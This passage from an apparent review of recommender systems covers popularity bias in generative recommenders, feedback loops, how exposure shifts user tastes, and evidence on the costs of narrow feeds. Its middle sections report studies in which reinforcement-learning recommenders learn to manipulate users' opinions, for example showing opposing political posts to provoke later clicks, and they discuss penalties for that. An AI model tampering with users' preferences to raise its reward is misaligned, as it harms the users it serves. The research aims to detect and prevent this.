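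Designers can also reward variety explicitly. The system in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) writes out its reasoning before recommending, and a correct recommendation receives a higher reward if the same reasoning also leads to a diverse set of items.

### Popularity bias grows from code to code

Generative recommenders can favour popular items even before reinforcement learning. In Li and colleagues' tests on the Beauty dataset, the supervised language model ranked 1,317 different items first, while SASRec ranked 3,407 first.

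One cause may be that these models generate an item's identifier one code at a time. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how often the TIGER model generated popular codes with how often those codes occurred in the test data. For the most popular group of codes, it reported amplification of 160% for the first code in the identifier, 200% for the second, 300% for the third and 325% for the fourth. The researchers supplied the correct earlier codes at each step, so these figures exclude the further effect of an early mistake.

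Part of this amplification may come from always choosing the most likely code. If one code is right 40% of the time and two others 30% each, a model with perfect estimates will still produce the first code every time. Lin and colleagues attribute the amplification to the models using the same encoded history and the same amount of computation for every code. Their method gives the model more detail about past items as generation proceeds and adds computation at each step. On the games data, it reduced the five most recommended items' share of all recommendations from 23% to 15%, and accuracy improved.

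In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace the bias to supervised training. Each training example raises the probability of the correct code and lowers the others. Codes that belong mainly to rare items are seldom correct, so most updates lower their probability. If a model overrates the popular code by a factor of at least $\gamma$ at each of $z$ points where a popular and a rare item compete, it overrates the popular item relative to the rare one by a factor of at least $\gamma^z$. With $\gamma = 1.5$ and three such points, $\gamma^z$ is about 3.4.

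The multiplication is sound, but the argument for γ > 1 is weaker because it leaves out the few updates that raise the probability of rare codes. These balance the updates that lower it once the model predicts a code as often as it occurs in the data. The argument therefore fits models that have learned rare codes poorly better than it fits supervised training in general. In practice, Yin and colleagues did find a strong preference for popular items, with the most popular 20% filling more than 97% of the recommendation lists of three generative recommenders.

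### Generative and older recommenders in a feedback loop

A recommender can strongly favour popular items at one moment and still narrow its recommendations slowly over time. Yang and colleagues used RecLoop, their simulation of shoppers for studying homogenisation, to compare two generative recommenders (TIGER and OneRec) with two older ones that score each item directly (SASRec and Mamba4Rec). They conclude that the generative models were generally less prone to narrowing, because the variety of categories in users' lists fell more slowly and lists stayed more distinct between users.

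The support is stronger in one dataset than in the other:

| After 15 cycles | SASRec | Mamba4Rec | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between users, office products | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Overlap between users, toys and games | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| Gini coefficient, toys and games | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.970 | 0.916 |

With office products, both generative models kept users' lists more distinct than the older models did. With toys and games, OneRec ended with the highest overlap between users' lists, and both generative models distributed exposure more unequally than the older ones. Their exposure was also more unequal at the start. SASRec's Gini coefficient rose from 0.598 during the simulation, while OneRec's barely changed.

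RecLoop does not test a frozen scorer's effect, because Yang and colleagues trained OneRec without reinforcement learning to keep the comparison fair.

The narrowing began with the first codes. With office products, the variety of TIGER's first codes, measured by entropy, fell by 54%, compared with 13% for its third and last codes. By the end, the ten most common first codes accounted for 87% of recommendations, up from 27%. The model still recommended different items, but within a few broad regions of the catalogue. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that bias grows towards the later codes, because they measured excess popularity at one moment, while Yang and colleagues measured the loss of variety over repeated retraining.

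Larger models covered more of the catalogue. On toys and games, a 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec still used 129 of the 256 possible first codes after 15 cycles, compared with 63 for a 0.5-billion version. But size may not reduce popularity bias itself. When Yin and colleagues enlarged another generative recommender from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the gap in accuracy between popular and unpopular items remained.

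## When users' tastes respond to what they are shown

Even a recommender that ignores popularity and knows a user's tastes perfectly can narrow what the user sees, if its recommendations change those tastes.

### Opposite assumptions, opposite policies

Suppose the commuter likes prank clips and cooking videos equally and has a 50% chance of finishing the first one of either kind. The commuter has time for four videos, and the app earns a point for each one finished. Each video raises the chance of finishing the next one from the same category by ten percentage points under *reinforcement* and lowers it by ten points under *satiation*.

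| Four videos | Expected number finished, reinforcement | Expected number finished, satiation |
|---|---|---|
| All from one category | 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.6 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Two from each | 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.2 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.8 |

When exposure reinforces a taste, the best policy creates a filter bubble without making any error. The commuter had no initial preference between the categories, so the first recommendation, which may be random, determines whether the bubble consists of pranks or cooking. A policy that maximises only the next reward also creates a bubble, because after one prank clip, a second has a 60% chance of earning a reward and a cooking video only 50%.

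Psychologists have evidence for both assumptions. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on the "mere exposure" effect, the tendency to like things more after repeated encounters. In one advertising experiment, each additional exposure raised ratings of a product's shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In other experiments, enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100 over three 15-second viewings, and enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points within its first minute.

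According to *Ex2Vec* (2023), a person's liking for an item rises with repeated exposure up to a maximum, after which more repetition leads to boredom. The boredom can also wear off, as in the example in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) of a diner who has eaten too much pizza.

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of repetition on 78 paid online workers. Everyone read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated them on a nine-point scale. One group rotated through the series, and the other read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. The group that rotated gave ratings that were 0.30 points higher on average.

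That average hid opposite responses. People who did not read comics every day rated them 0.94 points higher with rotation, while daily readers rated them 0.59 points higher in blocks. These subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each per reading order, and because the session lasted under 30 minutes, the experiment measured passing enjoyment more than lasting taste. Still, it suggests that a recommender built to expect either reinforcement or satiation from everyone will be wrong about many users.

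### Interest as a dynamical system

When Jiang and colleagues prove that repeated exposure can drive interest to extremes, they write $\mu_t$ for a user's interest in an item that the system shows in every round $t$. Positive numbers mean that the user likes the item and negative ones that the user dislikes it. Each display changes interest by an amount that depends on its present level and on chance, $\xi_t$:

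$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + f(\mu_t, \xi_t)$$

Interest is *weakly degenerate* if it keeps reaching new extremes, even if it returns in between. It is *strongly degenerate* if it moves away from its starting point without limit and stays away:

$$\text{weak: } \limsup_{t\to\infty} |\mu_t - \mu_0| = \infty \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \lim_{t\to\infty} |\mu_t - \mu_0| = \infty$$

Both must hold with probability 1. For several items, the distance combines the changes in all of them.

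The first theorem gives conditions for weak degeneracy. Let $F(\mu, x)$ be the probability that interest at level $\mu$ next changes by at most $x$. The theorem requires $F$ to be continuous at $x = 0$ and a threshold $\mu_\circ$ to exist such that

$$F(\mu,0) < 1 \ \text{ for all } \mu \ge \mu_\circ, \qquad F(\mu,0) > 0 \ \text{ for all } \mu \le \mu_\circ$$

Interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling. The proof uses the fact that a long enough run of moves in one direction will take interest outside any bounded range. Such a run has at least some fixed positive probability, so it is certain to happen over infinitely many rounds.

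These conditions are so mild that even a user who tires of repetition can meet them. Such a user's interest usually falls when it is high and recovers when it is low, but on very rare occasions it will still rise many times in a row. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence of a lasting change in taste.

The second theorem, on strong degeneracy, is more informative. It also requires that no single change in interest exceeds some fixed size and that, for some $\varepsilon > 0$, the expected change is above $\varepsilon$ when interest is high enough and below $-\varepsilon$ when it is low enough. Strong interest and strong dislike then both tend to intensify. Satiation violates the second requirement because it tends to make high interest fall.

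In a deterministic version of the model, a user's interest in an item, $\mu_t$, follows $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$, and its long-run behavior depends on the assumed value of $k$. If $k$ is positive, interest moves away from $-b/k$ exponentially. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$, however often the system shows the item. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real dynamics of users' interests are typically unknown.

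Curmei and colleagues object to models of this kind because nobody develops unlimited interest in one type of content. Jiang and colleagues show that their theorems also work on a bounded scale, where degeneracy means approaching one end of it. But Curmei and colleagues also doubt that people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. In their own model of mere exposure, a user's taste $\pi_t$ moves a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards each item $v_t$ that the system shows:

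$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma(v_t - \pi_t)$$

In this model, a user's taste can narrow even though interest cannot grow without limit, since taste never moves past the items themselves. With γ = 0.1, showing one item 22 times closes about 90% of the gap between the user's taste and that item. A recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating will therefore pull the user's taste towards whatever it repeats.

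### Better knowledge, faster narrowing

Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user who sees five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. The user clicks on an item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, where μ is the user's interest in that item. This probability is 50% at an interest of 0, 88% at 2 and more than 99% at 5. Each item has its own δ, and the user's interest in a displayed item rises by δ after a click and falls by δ otherwise.

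The paper compared five recommenders. One chose items at random, and two, UCB and Thompson sampling, learned from clicks while exploring. The "Oracle" used the user's exact current interests to show the five items that interested them most. The "Optimal Oracle" showed the five items with the largest δ. Every recommender except the random one soon concentrated on a few strongly reinforced items. Interests changed fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice.

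Jiang and colleagues argue that the Optimal Oracle maximises both long-run clicks and the speed of degeneration. When δ is large, each click raises the user's interest more, which makes the next click more likely. Over thousands of rounds, an item whose appeal grows quickly can therefore earn more clicks than one the user prefers at the start. The changes in taste that produce these extra clicks also count as degeneration.

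The argument holds only for items in which interest rises. The expected change in interest is δ(2p − 1), where p is the probability of a click, so an item with a large δ that the user initially dislikes tends to become less appealing. The Optimal Oracle chooses items without using present interest and would keep showing that item even as clicks disappeared. In the simulation, interests moved in both directions under this rule. The Oracle maximises the speed of change, but a recommender that also used present interest could earn more clicks.

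The simulation also includes some satiation, because Jiang and colleagues drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, and a click lowers interest when δ is negative. About half the items therefore fail the conditions of the second theorem, although the paper applies it to all of them. The main result still holds because recommenders that optimize for clicks settle on the items for which clicks raise interest.

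Enough exploration slows the narrowing. Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's rankings sped up degeneration, because it led to recommendations of items whose appeal grew faster than that of the items originally ranked highest. More noise spread the recommendations out and slowed degeneration.

A growing catalogue can stop this degeneration. If the catalogue is fixed, the system must show at least one item infinitely often, and interest in that item may then change without limit. If at least five new items arrive per round, the system can limit how often it shows each one. In a test over 10,000 rounds, Thompson sampling stopped the degeneration only when the catalogue grew at this rate. Random choice and UCB, which tries every new item first, needed fewer new items. Both oracles continued to degenerate at every growth rate tested.

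This remedy assumes that interest in one item does not affect interest in another. If a platform adds thousands of prank clips a day and each one strengthens the same taste for pranks, the larger catalogue provides little protection.

### The gain from making users easier to please

The Oracle changed the user's tastes as a side effect of satisfying them. A policy trained on rewards over many rounds can also learn to change tastes because doing so raises later rewards. This can happen if some users are easier to please or predict than others, and the policy can make the harder users more like the easier ones.

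Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ask when a learning system will act on an incentive to influence later rounds. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. One might expect a discount factor of 0 to hide an incentive of this kind.

The researchers tested this with a simple game in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should never cooperate, and agents trained by REINFORCE almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, agents often cooperated, although each one still optimised only its present reward. Agents trained by Q-learning,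 a form of value learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even without population-based training.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which the top article always raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked the article used the service more. Selecting the recommenders with the most accurate click predictions made accuracy improve faster, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The simulation guaranteed some change in interests, so this shows only that selection increased it. Rotating the recommenders between separate groups of readers, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, had worked in the simple game but did not work well here.

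Platforms also select between recommenders. A company that tests several versions for a month and keeps the one with the highest engagement favors any influence on users that raises engagement within that month, even if each version was designed only to predict the next click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study policies that optimise long-term reward directly. In their causal graph, a recommendation affects the user's unrecorded opinions, which affect later clicks and, through them, the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its reward through this path. A policy "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make had recommendations not affected opinions.

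In their simulation, a system recommends 30 political posts one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers assume that seeing posts from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side. This assumption draws on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. They trained a Q-learning policy on five types of user, with a discount factor of 0.999.

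For roughly the first quarter of the session, the policy showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts to test their responses. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. It then switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped, while centrists, whose opinions the system could not change, got posts that matched their initial preferences.

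When the policy shows opposing posts, it gives up clicks now for clicks later, and the discount factor determines whether the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a user clicks on left-wing posts 30% of the time and right-wing posts 10% of the time, and that each right-wing post raises the left-wing rate by a twentieth, so the first raises it to 31.5%. Showing that first right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.2 expected clicks now and gains 0.015 on each later left-wing post. At a discount factor of 0.999, the trade is worthwhile if at least 14 left-wing posts follow. At 0.9 it never is, because all the later gains together are worth at most 0.135 clicks.

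A simple comparison policy earned a similar reward to the tampering policy. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training still repeatedly led to the tampering policy. The comparison also suggests that, in this simulation, a platform could have avoided tampering with little loss of reward.

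A recommender can influence users' tastes and still make what they consume more varied. Curmei and colleagues designed one that shows only items in the direction the user's taste has recently moved. When simulated users' tastes shifted toward whatever they were shown (the mere-exposure effect), it achieved higher engagement and more diverse consumption than a standard method, because it kept pushing users toward new tastes. When tastes were fixed, it did worse than the standard method. A platform that monitored only engagement and diversity would therefore see an improvement and miss the manipulation.

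### Penalising changes in preference

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a policy would change users' preferences before deploying it. They train a user model on past recommendations and choices to estimate each user's next preferences. They can then simulate a new policy and compare the resulting preferences with the user's initial preferences and with what they call "natural" preferences, those the user would develop with a random recommender.

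The penalised policy maximises the sum of three scores, which measure how much the user would engage with the same recommendations under the preferences the policy produces, under their initial preferences, and under their natural preferences. Recommendations that appeal only to tastes the policy created score badly on the last two.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences they expect to be more satisfying. The researchers made users with certain preferences more predictable, so the policies could earn more reward by shifting users toward those preferences. The table gives results for policies trained and evaluated with access to the users' true behaviour.

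| Engagement, judged by | Next reward only | Many rounds | Next reward only, penalised | Many rounds, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences the policy produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning over many rounds raised engagement by 31% but led to recommendations that were worthless by the users' original standards. Optimising only the next reward also shifted preferences, though less. The penalty largely prevented the shift in the many-round policy but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few platforms would agree. The penalised policy's high scores in the last two rows are expected, since it was trained to optimise those measures.

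In practice, a platform would have to rely on the learned user model. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained policies against that model instead. But the model underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised many-round policy, scoring its recommendations at 1.28 under initial preferences when the true score was −0.08. The model still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one.

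### Evidence from users

Users in the simulations of tampering do nothing to protect their tastes. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who limit what they consume to keep their opinions from drifting. Simulated users who consumed at a constant rate drifted furthest. Those who consumed less and less returned to their original opinions, but eventually got no benefit from the platform. A sequel, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), adds the influence of friends and identifies conditions under which users are better off adapting, even though they consume less. Users can only protect themselves this way if they notice the drift, and people in a comfortable filter bubble may not notice it.

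The recommender's objective matters too. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) treats recommendation as an optimal-control problem, in which the system steers opinions towards a goal over an unlimited period. It derives mathematical conditions that separate well-behaved systems from those that can produce pathological opinions, so knowing that a system plans ahead is not enough to predict harm.

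Field evidence on changing tastes is hard to interpret, because a log would show growing interest after exposure whether the user's tastes had changed or the recommender had only learned more about them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on a short-video platform in which temporarily showing users more of a category had a lasting effect. The paper attributes this effect to the recommender's learning, not to persuasion. Such a campaign can reveal an interest that the recommender had underestimated, and the recommender then keeps supplying the category after the campaign ends.

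In another field experiment, reported in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers gave users of the short-video app Douyin an incentive to turn off personalisation for four weeks. Afterwards, these users spent less time on the app than a control group and viewed it more negatively, but their opinions were no more or less polarised. This suggests that a personalised feed can affect people's habits without polarising them, though four weeks may be too short to undo earlier changes in opinion.

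### Harmful change and learning

A recommender that never changed anyone's tastes would be a poor one. Krueger and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The commuter's growing enjoyment of the guitar lessons is also worth allowing.

Yet a policy that opens with a guitar lesson would count as exploiting user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. The policy shows the lesson first only because lessons increase the commuter's later enjoyment; otherwise it would open with the prank clip, which the commuter watches for longer. The definition applies whenever a system uses its influence on users, whether or not that influence is harmful. A penalty based on initial preferences has the same problem, because it would discourage later lessons that only a more practised player enjoys.

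*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the problem explicit by giving each set of preferences θ its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The same recommendation can then be bad by a person's earlier preferences and good by their later ones. The notation doesn't specify which preferences should count. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system tied to historical preferences becomes steadily less suitable as people's values change, so always favouring the earlier preferences doesn't solve the problem.

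*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences compared with a baseline policy. Its main concern is large or rapid changes that leave the person worse off. Limits on size and speed would prevent some manipulation, but they could also restrict an intensive guitar course and allow compulsive viewing to develop slowly.

A better test is whether the person, knowing how the change came about, is glad of it. The commuter might well be glad of the lessons, but a left-wing user is unlikely to be glad of right-wing posts chosen to provoke a reaction that makes later clicks more reliable. It would also help to know whether the new interest persists when the feed stops promoting it. Click logs contain neither kind of evidence, so a platform would have to ask its users and withhold some recommendations from a random group.

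## What narrow recommendations cost users and platforms

People who see too much of the same thing may enjoy it less and return less often. The platform then loses viewing time and subscribers, and it learns less about its own catalogue. Logs from video, music and image-sharing services fit this account, but experiments support it less consistently. In some experiments, people used the platform more when the recommendations were narrower.

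### Repetition within an hour

In 2022, Gao and colleagues reported a field study of overexposure on Kuaishou. It covered 7,176 users during one week in August 2020, with 34.2 million views of 3.1 million videos. Each video had one to four of 31 category tags. The researchers used two proxies for satisfaction, the share of a video's length that the user watched (the watching ratio) and the time the user spent in its comments section.

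The average watching ratio and the average time in comments were both lower when the user had watched more videos with the same tag in one hour. Both were also lower when less time had passed since the user's last video with that tag.

Gao and colleagues conclude that repetition lowers satisfaction. Their smallest group contained more than 31,000 views, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but scrolling speed could produce the same pattern. If a quarter of a feed is prank clips, a user who watches each video for 60 seconds sees 60 videos in an hour, 15 of them pranks, while a user who watches each for 20 seconds sees 180, 45 of them pranks. If the videos are equally long, the faster user sees more repetition and has a lower watching ratio, even if repetition has no effect. Faster scrolling also shortens the time between prank clips.

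The users in the study averaged about 680 views a day. At 30 seconds per view, that would take more than five and a half hours, so many of the views were probably brief. Gao and colleagues cite the study as a reason for the exit rule in their simulated tests, but it didn't measure whether repetition made people leave the app.

### Coming back the next day

In their 2023 study, Gao and colleagues measured Day-1 retention, the probability that a user returns the day after using the service, in two sets of logs. KuaiRand-27K records 322 million interactions between 27,285 Kuaishou users and 32 million videos in spring 2022. LFM-1b records 1.09 billion plays by 120,322 users of the music service Last.fm in 2013 and 2014.

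They compared retention with the daily repeat rate, which is the number of views per category, as before, or per video. For music, it is the number of plays per artist or per track. A user who views five videos from three categories a total of 20 times in a day has an item-level rate of 4 and a category-level rate of 6.67. On Kuaishou, the category-level rate is more informative because the app avoids recommending the same video twice.

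Activity is a confounder, since heavy users tend to have higher repeat rates and are more likely to return anyway. Gao and colleagues therefore grouped users by daily views or plays. In both the video and the music data, retention fell as the repeat rate rose in nearly all groups.

People in such a group have a similar number of views, so a high category-level repeat rate means they saw few categories. For example, among people who watched 100 videos in a day, those who saw five categories were less likely to return than those who saw 20. Remaining differences in activity within a group are unlikely to explain this, because extra views would tend to raise both the repeat rate and the chance of return.

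Gao and colleagues treat the repeat rate as a measure of the Matthew effect, but its formula does not include popularity. A user who watched only obscure chess videos would have a very high repeat rate. The finding is therefore about repetition, and is evidence about filter bubbles only to the extent that the recommender caused the repetition. Many of the Last.fm users may have chosen to replay the same tracks.

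### Variety with and without depth

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) represented each song as a point in space, with songs that often share a playlist close together. They called listeners narrow if their songs were clustered and broad if they were spread out. They then checked which of the tens of millions of subscribers active in July 2018 had left a year later.

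| Activity in July 2018 | Narrow listeners who left | Broad listeners who left |
|---|---|---|
| Least active | 30 percentage points above average | 5 points above average |
| Highly active | 3 points above average | 7 points below average |

Among the most active users of the free version, the broadest listeners were 35 percentage points more likely to become subscribers than the narrowest. Almost all users listened more narrowly when an algorithm or editor chose the songs than when they chose for themselves. Users whose listening broadened over the year also shifted towards choosing songs themselves.

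Breadth was fairly stable, though, with a correlation of 0.56 between users' scores a year apart, so it may reflect the type of listener more than the effect of the recommendations. Anderson and colleagues point out that an engaged music lover might both listen broadly and stay on the platform.

Variety is not always a good sign. Wang and colleagues' July 2026 analysis of what preceded regular use of Pinterest examined variety as well as clicks and saves. They started with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the two previous weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. They distinguished shallow diversity, meaning light interaction with many categories, from deep engagement across different categories.

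When Wang and colleagues ranked each person's behaviour on the day in question against that person's own history, both deep and shallow diversity were associated with later regular use. They then divided each count by the number of images the person had seen and subtracted the person's usual value. Deep diversity was still positively associated with later regular use, but the associations for shallow diversity and for using many parts of the app became negative. They infer that these shallow signals mainly reflected how much people had browsed.

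Dividing by the number of images may explain part of the change. Someone who sees 50 images might interact with ten categories, and someone who sees 200 might interact with 20, because new categories become scarcer as browsing continues. The heavier browser has more variety in total but half as much per image. If heavier browsers are also more likely to become regular users, variety per image will be negatively associated with regular use even if variety does no harm. Deep engagement is rarer, so this problem probably affects it less.

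Wang and colleagues also found that the median time before people returned was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after briefer ones. They describe this evidence as observational, not causal.

### What the logs leave open

A person's mood can affect both how varied their viewing is and whether they return. Someone who spends a bad evening watching one kind of comedy may not open the app the next day, whatever it recommended. Taste is another confounder, because a person who cares only about chess will get a narrow feed from an accurate recommender and may also have fewer reasons to return.

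Session length is also hard to account for. If variety makes people watch more, and watching more makes them more likely to return, then comparing only users with the same number of views hides part of variety's benefit. But ignoring session length would let differences in free time distort the comparison.

An experiment would have to randomly assign users different amounts of variety while keeping the recommendations equally appealing. Anderson and colleagues note that this is hard to design because "diverse" listening can range from well curated to completely random. The experiment would also need to run for months, include people who leave, and ask participants whether they are satisfied.

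It would also need many participants. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the usual rate of return and δ is the change to be detected. If 80% of users normally return within a week, detecting a relative rise of 0.1%, to 80.08%, takes about four million users per group.

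Live tests typically show small effects. *ConAlign* (2026) reports a Kuaishou test in which daily users rose by 0.069% and the number of categories in which a user showed sustained interest rose by 0.097%. When Pinterest rewarded engagement with interests new to the user, sessions with a meaningful action rose by 0.1%. Variety and use can therefore rise together, but these tests changed more than variety, so they do not show that variety caused the increase in use.

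### Narrower recommendations that won

In *WatchLens*, Kim and Lee (2026) changed variety more directly. Thirty students used a video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The home feed always drew evenly on five categories. Beside each playing video, the site listed other videos, either from the same category or from all five. Every student had two days with each kind of list. One group started with the varied lists and the other with the same-category lists.

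| Median across students | Varied list | Same-category list |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each video | 34.0 seconds | 44.8 seconds |
| Viewing time per session | 700 seconds | 1,079 seconds |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |

The same-category list did better on every measure. Students left the site after a video at similar rates (2.5% with the same-category list and 3.0% with the varied one), but they went back to the home feed more often with the varied list. The experiment shows that recommending videos from the same category can hold attention for a few days, at least when a varied home feed is one click away. It doesn't show what happens when recommendations are narrow across the whole app, or whether the students were more satisfied.

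A much larger experiment at Spotify had broadly similar results. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, one group saw ten podcasts chosen using their music history, and the other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. The personalised list raised podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the variety of categories per person was 11.5% lower with the personalised list, and listeners differed more from one another.

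This is evidence against relying on popularity, and against the idea that narrower listening always means less engagement. But the drop in variety is hard to interpret. Streams rose because more people tried podcasts, and those who did so because of the personalised list streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each on average. With so few podcasts per person, the measure of variety depends heavily on how many category tags each podcast has.

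More diverse recommendations also did better in a live test. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) describes a test at Yahoo! Answers, a site where users answered each other's questions. Recommending questions purely by similarity did worse than the control. After the researchers made the lists more diverse, users gave 17% more answers and spent 10% longer on the site each day.

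### When popular items sell better

Recommending popular items can be profitable, partly because popularity sometimes reflects quality. Jannach and Jugovac describe a randomised experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at a North American online retailer. Recommendations increased sales of niche products, but increased sales of popular products more, so niche products lost market share. Individual customers often explored more of the catalogue, but similar customers explored the same products.

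Results from news sites vary. Personalised recommendations on Google News got 38% more clicks on average than a list of popular stories, but the popular list got more clicks on some days with major celebrity news. A simple ranking by recent popularity was among the best methods in a test at Forbes.com. On another news site, random recommendations got more clicks than the most popular articles.

Jannach and Jugovac warn that clicks on popular items often overstate a recommender's value, since some customers would have found those items anyway. They add that tests lasting only a few weeks can miss later benefits of less popular items, such as customers discovering a new product category. In an extreme example of a misleading short test, a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, made its results worse, and searches per user rose because people had to search more to find what they wanted.

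### Polarisation is a different outcome

Many people worry about filter bubbles because of politics. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. In the balanced version, two recommendations agreed with the video just watched and two opposed it, while in the slanted version three agreed and one opposed it.

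The slanted version changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. It shifted policy attitudes measurably in only two cases, by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and their attitudes again barely changed. Participants in the first three experiments spent an average of 23 minutes watching, so the results do not rule out effects from months of exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

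These findings do not rule out that filter bubbles reduce satisfaction. A viewer can tire of one-sided videos without changing their opinion, or become more extreme while still enjoying them. Viewing time is closer to engagement. Among political moderates, slanted recommendations increased it by 7.3 minutes in one experiment for those who started with a liberal video, and reduced it by 4.9 minutes in another for those who started with a conservative one.

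### What platforms lose

If narrow recommendations drive people away, even a small increase in departures is expensive. A service that loses 2% of its subscribers each month keeps each one for 50 months on average. At 2.5%, the average falls to 40 months, so the service earns a fifth less from each subscriber.

Relying on popularity can also reduce everyday use. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million US Netflix users to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. It measured engagement as the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, and concentration as the sum of each title's squared share of viewing.

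| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

A 42.5% rise in concentration is equivalent to spreading the same viewing evenly over 30% fewer titles. Random recommendations made viewing slightly less concentrated but reduced engagement the most, so variety was not enough without a good match to users' tastes. These are model estimates, not results of switching recommenders. However, the model predicted shifts in viewing fairly well in a separate experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

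Narrow recommendations also leave a platform knowing less about new items. Suppose users click on a platform's usual choice 10% of the time. Of 100 new videos, 99 would attract clicks 5% of the time and one would do so 15% of the time. If the platform shows each new video 400 times, it loses about 2,000 clicks compared with showing the usual choice, but it can identify the best new video, which gets about 60 clicks while each of the others gets about 20. If the platform then shows that video a million times in place of the usual choice, it gains 50,000 clicks, which a policy that never tries new videos would miss.

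### What creators lose

Creators who are recommended less reach a smaller audience and often earn less. The Netflix estimates suggest that creators of moderately popular titles have the most to lose from a less personalized system. Zielnicki and colleagues found that targeting the right users helped these titles most, because they appeal to a sizeable but specific audience. Very niche titles gained less from targeting, and very popular ones need less of it.

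Concentration can also change what creators make. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the variety of what people consume may determine whether producing many cheap works for small audiences or a few expensive ones for a mass audience is profitable. If a platform favours established hits, newcomers may stop producing, which would leave the recommender with fewer works to choose from.

An ordinary product test would miss this effect. If a platform gives a new recommender to 1% of its users, creators still depend on the other 99% for most of their audience and have little reason to change what they make. To measure creators' response, a platform would have to vary exposure for randomly chosen creators, or change the recommender for a whole market, then track what they produce.

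## Testing a many-round policy without live users

Researchers can rarely try a recommender on a real platform, so they test most remedies for popularity bias and filter bubbles on recorded or simulated user behavior. The results are more reliable the more closely that behavior matches how people act when they watch one video after another.

### Why held-out clicks are not enough

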